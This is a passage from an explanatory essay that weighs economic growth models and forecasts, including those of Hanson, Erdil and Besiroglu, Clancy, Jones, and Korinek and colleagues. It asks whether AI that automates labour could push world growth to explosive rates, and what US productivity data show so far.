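In a third account, growth moves through several stages, each with its own steady rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits this pattern to estimates of world output going back two million years. In Hanson's preferred version, output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, and about every 900 years after farming took over around 4900 BCE. The industrial stage has a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the transition to it is so gradual that the world economy had not yet reached that rate by 1998. Growth in each new stage is more than 100 times faster than in the one before.

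Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, the type of curve that Roodman's equation produces without noise. That hyperbolic curve reached infinity in 2004. But we would expect Hanson's model to fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers, far more than a hyperbolic curve needs.

Hanson then estimated that if the next stage resembled earlier ones, output would double every one to three weeks. At one doubling every two weeks, output would grow about 67 million times in a year, far more than 30%. But this estimate rests on very few past transitions, and the model has done poorly on timing. If the industrial stage had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next stage would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Hanson also expected industry to become the dominant source of output around 2020, on the way to growth of nearly 12%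 a year, but world growth today shows no sign of this.

### What each account implies for the objection

The gradual acceleration account damages the objection most because, if it is right, 150 years of steady growth at the frontier are the exception. But it does not make explosive growth the default forecast, because its central prediction, that growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, has failed since the 1960s. Someone who uses it to forecast 30% growth needs a reason to think that the old feedback between output and ideas will return.

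The objection is strongest if growth sped up in a single step. Growth of 2% or 3% would then be the normal pace of an industrial economy, and the much slower growth before it would be little guide to what comes next. Even so, that step is a precedent for a large change in the growth rate. Davidson argues that anyone who rules out another step has to explain why, and that failing to imagine one is not enough, since people in 1600 could not have imagined modern industry. If the rise of farming also counts, there have been two steps in about 12,000 years, which implies a chance of slightly under 2% per century, not far from the 3% implied by Davidson's dates for tenfold rises.

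If growth has accelerated in several steps, its steadiness in modern times is weak evidence against another step, because growth is steady within each stage until the next one begins. But forecasters of explosive growth also cannot extrapolate a trend line, and there have been too few steps to predict when the next would come, how large it would be, or whether AI would cause it.

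## Why growth stayed near 2% through electricity and computers, and whether AI differs

The objection's last premise is that AI is like electricity, engines and computers, none of which raised the growth rate. To judge this premise, we need to know why they didn't. Economists have two main explanations.

In Jones's account, ideas get harder to find within any one kind of technology. If a country had stopped at steam power, its growth would have faded as engineers ran out of large improvements to make. The blog survival8 (2026), summarising this account, explains the steady growth by comparing it with the "counterfactual", meaning what growth would have been without the newer inventions. Electricity and computers raised growth above that level, but only enough to keep it at 2%. AI might do the same for the next few decades, as the objector expects. But on this account, steady growth doesn't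 prove that inventions have small effects, and a technology that more than offset the slowdown would raise growth above 2%.

The other explanation is slower population growth. For most of history, more people produced more ideas, better ideas raised output, and higher output fed more people. The demographic transition broke this loop in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. With Erdil and Besiroglu's parameter values, income per person grows about 1.4 times as fast as population in the long run. (They give roughly this figure for total output, but their equations imply that total output grows about 2.4 times as fast as population.) Since human populations cannot grow by more than a few percent a year, long-run growth in income per person is also limited to a few percent a year.

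These explanations are compatible, and Jones developed much of the theory behind both, but they suggest different questions about AI. AI resembles electricity if it mainly gives people new ideas to work on, but it could restore the loop if it supplies new workers.

### Labour that an economy can build

Erdil and Besiroglu accept the objection for technologies such as fusion but make an exception for AI because of how it could affect labour, the most important input to production. Investment can add machines or power stations, which economists call accumulable inputs, but it cannot add workers in the same way. Fusion would make energy cheaper, but energy is already accumulable. AI that could do a person's job cheaply would make labour accumulable for the first time.

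Their model shows why this matters. Output depends on technology and on everything that investment can increase:

Y = A × K^β

Technology improves at a rate that depends on research spending and on how advanced it already is:

growth rate of A ∝ I^λ / A^φ

Y is output, and K is the stock of accumulable inputs. A is total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from given inputs, and I is investment in research. The exponent β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra research speeds up progress, and φ how quickly progress gets harder as technology advances. Growth accelerates if

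λ/φ + β > 1

The ratio λ/φ is the percentage by which technology eventually improves if research spending stays 1% higher. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' work on the US economy, so β must exceed 1 − 0.32 = 0.68.

Suppose an economy doubles both its accumulable inputs and its research spending. If β is 0.68, the extra inputs multiply output by 1.6, and better technology eventually multiplies it by another 1.25. Output doubles, which is just enough to fund the next doubling of inputs and research. If β is 1, output grows to 2.5 times its original level, which is enough to more than double both in the next round.

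Electricity and computers do not meet this condition. Erdil and Besiroglu give labour a weight of 0.7 in production in a related calculation, which leaves 0.3 for machines. With β at 0.3, the sum is only 0.62. Better machines raise A or K, but people still supply the other 0.7. AI that replaced workers would move that 0.7 into K and bring β close to 1. This is a good answer to the charge of special pleading, because no earlier invention had this effect.

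The condition says only that growth will accelerate, however, and not how soon it will reach 30%. For that, Erdil and Besiroglu have a separate calculation, which assumes no technological progress at all. The economy invests in machines and digital workers, and its long-run growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of building an AI that does one worker's job and s is the share of output that the economy saves. From chip prices and an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, they put c at about $15,000. The economy then has to save 20% of its output, which is an ordinary rate. But the $15,000 buys computing hardware and not a robot body, so it is too low for a plumber.

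The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects that models of this type depend on a "knife edge": if returns to investment diminish even slightly, growth eventually slows. This objection applies to the calculation with no technological progress, but it is weaker against the condition above, where new ideas leave a margin of 0.32. The conclusions also don't depend on a single model. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economic literature on advanced AI and found that automating production typically speeds up growth and that automating research speeds it up further.

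Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the record of past technologies is "very unlikely" to block explosive growth, which on their scale means a chance of 1% to 10%. This estimate is less informative than it looks because they treat regulation, scarce inputs and slow automation as separate objections, and say that if those fail, the record adds nothing further. An objector could answer that such obstacles are why growth stayed near 2% through past technologies.

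Overall, they estimate that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", or 33% to 66%, given AI that can do nearly everything people do. They call probabilities below 20% unreasonably low. In their introduction they also give even odds to a stronger claim, that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100, but they argue only for the first, conditional claim.

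### The tasks that machines leave to people

The economist Matt Clancy accepts most of this theory. In his 2023 debate with Besiroglu, he agreed that growth could explode if machines did everything, but he doubted that it would before then. Machines have already replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and the people who did calculations by hand. Those workers moved to other jobs, and growth stayed at 2%.

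Clancy and Besiroglu discuss a simple model of how this could happen, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose inventing things takes 100 different tasks, all essential, with 10 researchers on each. In the first year, machines take over one task, and its researchers move to the other 99, which now have about 10.1 people each. But ideas are getting harder to find, so each task needs 1% more hours than before. The extra people are just enough to keep progress at its old speed, and growth stays at 2%.

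The balance lasts only if machines take over 1% of the *remaining* tasks each year, which would leave people still doing 37% of the original tasks after a century. If machines instead took over one of the original 100 tasks every year, the displaced researchers would crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, and progress would speed up. Steady growth in Clancy's model therefore depends on automation never finishing, and he acknowledges that growth can explode if automation becomes much faster or reaches 100%.

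Besiroglu argues that earlier machines automated small parts of production and businesses had to reorganise around them at great expense, whereas an AI that could do anything a person can do would take over many tasks at once. Its abilities would also improve with computing power, which money can buy. He expects computing power to grow from enough to automate 20% of tasks to enough for 90% within a few decades. As evidence of the pace, he says that the computation used to train AI doubled every six months for a decade, a rise of about 100 million times, though twenty doublings are a rise of only about a million times. Clancy replied that the increase had not affected economic growth. That was true in 2023, but the AI systems of the time could do few paid jobs from start to finish.

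Besiroglu also thinks that partial automation could be enough for a time. His paper with Erdil has a formula for the total gain in output when machines can produce unlimited amounts in every task they can do, and displaced workers move to the rest:

output multiplies by (1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the scarce tasks limit total output. If people must still do 25% of tasks and σ is 1/3, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider pessimistic, output rises eightfold. If people must still do 10%, it rises 32-fold.

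Whether an eightfold rise is explosive depends on how long it takes. Growth would average almost 30% a year if the rise took eight years, but about 5% if it took 40. The slower rate would still be remarkable, but it is well within the range that fast-growing countries have already reached.

Even slow automation can end in a burst of growth if it eventually reaches every task. If σ is 0.5 and machines take over one of the original 100 tasks each year, the formula gives output growth of 2% in the first year, 4% when half the tasks are left, and 31% in the 93rd year, which begins with eight tasks left. Erdil and Besiroglu argue more generally that the last tasks are the most valuable to automate because they hold back all the others. The calculation is artificial, since no machine produces unlimited amounts of anything, but it shows that 92 years of growth below 30% would not rule out explosive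 growth in the 93rd.

Jones gets a much smaller effect from partial automation. In his illustrative calculation, reported by Conversable Economist, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula would give 183% for automating half of all tasks with σ at 1/3. Lowering σ to 0.2 and assuming that displaced workers don't move into the remaining tasks reduces the gain to Jones's 19%. If they do move, the gain with σ at 0.2 is 138%. Much of the disagreement about partial automation is therefore about whether, and how quickly, displaced workers such as accountants can become productive in other jobs, such as nursing or electrical work.

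Clancy doubts that the bottlenecks will clear quickly. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks", such as clinical trials, planning permission, crops that take months to grow, and audiences who want to see human performers. In industries where nothing holds AI back, he expects prices to collapse, leaving those industries a small share of GDP. He put the chance of explosive growth at 10% to 20%, and Besiroglu put it at 65%, both assuming AI that can do most or all human tasks. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade, or about 20% a year. That rate is lower than 30%, but a brief lucky spell is much less likely to meet the definition. Nearly all of Clancy's range falls within what Erdil and Besiroglu later called unreasonably low.

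Besiroglu's argument about complete automation is stronger, and Clancy does not really contest it. On partial automation, a century of evidence supports Clancy, though Besiroglu gives a reason to think that the next few decades will be different. Epoch AI, which Besiroglu helped to found, has since reported that bottlenecks held back growth less than its researchers had expected in simulations with its own growth model. This gives Besiroglu some support, but the simulations include only the bottlenecks that the researchers built into the model.

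### How fast automation would have to be

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti develop the case for bottlenecks in *Past Automation and Future A.I.: How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*. They estimate how much of past growth came from automation, and treat tasks that machines cannot do as a serious limit on future growth. They assume that tasks substitute for one another even less easily than a σ of 0.5 would imply. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* considers this a reasonable way to measure the past, but criticizes the model for including nothing specific to AI. That criticism is fair if AI can eventually do every task, but it matters less until then, because an essential task that still needs a person limits output whatever kind of machine does the others.

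Jones also co-wrote the most detailed recent scenarios. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic. Korinek heads transformative AI economic studies at Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). The paper states that its views are not necessarily the company's.

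| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% today) | 59% | 56% | 45% |

Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to these scenarios. They measure growth in logarithms, so 15.4% is 16.6% in ordinary terms. That is a little over half of the explosive threshold, and it applies to only one country. The extreme scenario also leaves nearly 18% of cognitive workers unemployed.

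The main assumption behind the extreme scenario is that AI use will grow quickly. By the paper's estimates, AI could help with 14% of the economy's tasks in mid-2026 and people used it for about a tenth of that work, so it was involved in 1.4% of all tasks. For that share to reach 30% by the start of 2030, it would have to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years.

The restored feedback loop between output and ideas contributes almost nothing to this result. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because physical work still limits the pace of research. The growth comes from rapidly automating existing cognitive work, and it would fade once that work was automated, unless robots or automated research provided a further boost. The model leaves out advances in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so Korinek and colleagues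 think their figure for research is probably a minimum.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. They say that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, and they accept that a textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. Moll has bet against 15% growth by 2033, so he has a financial interest in being right.

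They list five assumptions that would all have to hold:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
- Someone can afford the extra output, and firms invest to make it.
- AI does not enable cyberattacks that destroy a lot of value.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

The list is too demanding, at least for a single year of double-digit growth. The extreme scenario reaches 15% with almost no contribution from automated research. But its growth depends on the assumption about speed, where Moll and Imas's case is strongest. They also suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before naming a growth rate. An answer of "twice as rich" implies growth of only 4.7% a year, while the extreme scenario's 16.6% would make people ten times as rich.

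Moll and Imas say they are not arguing about 2080 or 2100, so their forecast is consistent with Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds for the century. The claim that full automation would greatly raise growth has a good deal of support. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, for example, uses US data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself. With no other improvement in technology, it could double in about a year. This is the fastest possible rate, and it assumes the economy concentrates on the industries that matter most for making more machines.

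The claim that automation will arrive fast enough to produce a year of 30% growth is much less secure. Growth that fast would require AI that can do physical as well as cognitive work, and businesses and governments would have to adopt it within years instead of decades. The growth models don't show that either will happen. The history of electricity and computers is still useful evidence on this point, because both were adopted slowly.

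### What the US figures show so far

In 2021 the Yale economist William Nordhaus published tests for whether runaway growth was approaching. He reasoned that if machines were replacing labour, productivity growth should speed up and the owners of capital should receive a rising share of income. He concluded that runaway growth was not near.

US economic growth is still ordinary, with GDP growing at an annual rate of 1.75% in the first half of 2026, according to Haver Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Productivity growth looks stronger. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that he estimated productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and that the benefits of earlier investment in AI were starting to appear. He added that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth.

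Economists at the Federal Reserve are more doubtful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far, and attribute the recent improvement mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) sees signs of a productivity gain "if you squint". He estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment, and that the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. These effects come from spending on AI, so they would occur even if the data centres turned out to be useless.

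We should expect small effects at this stage, even if the extreme scenario is correct. Under the assumptions of Korinek and colleagues, AI should have raised total factor productivity by between 0.25% and 0.4% by mid-2026, depending on the scenario. No official statistic could reliably detect a difference that small. Their scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how quickly AI is improving and spreading, although an unrelated economic shock could hide the early signs.
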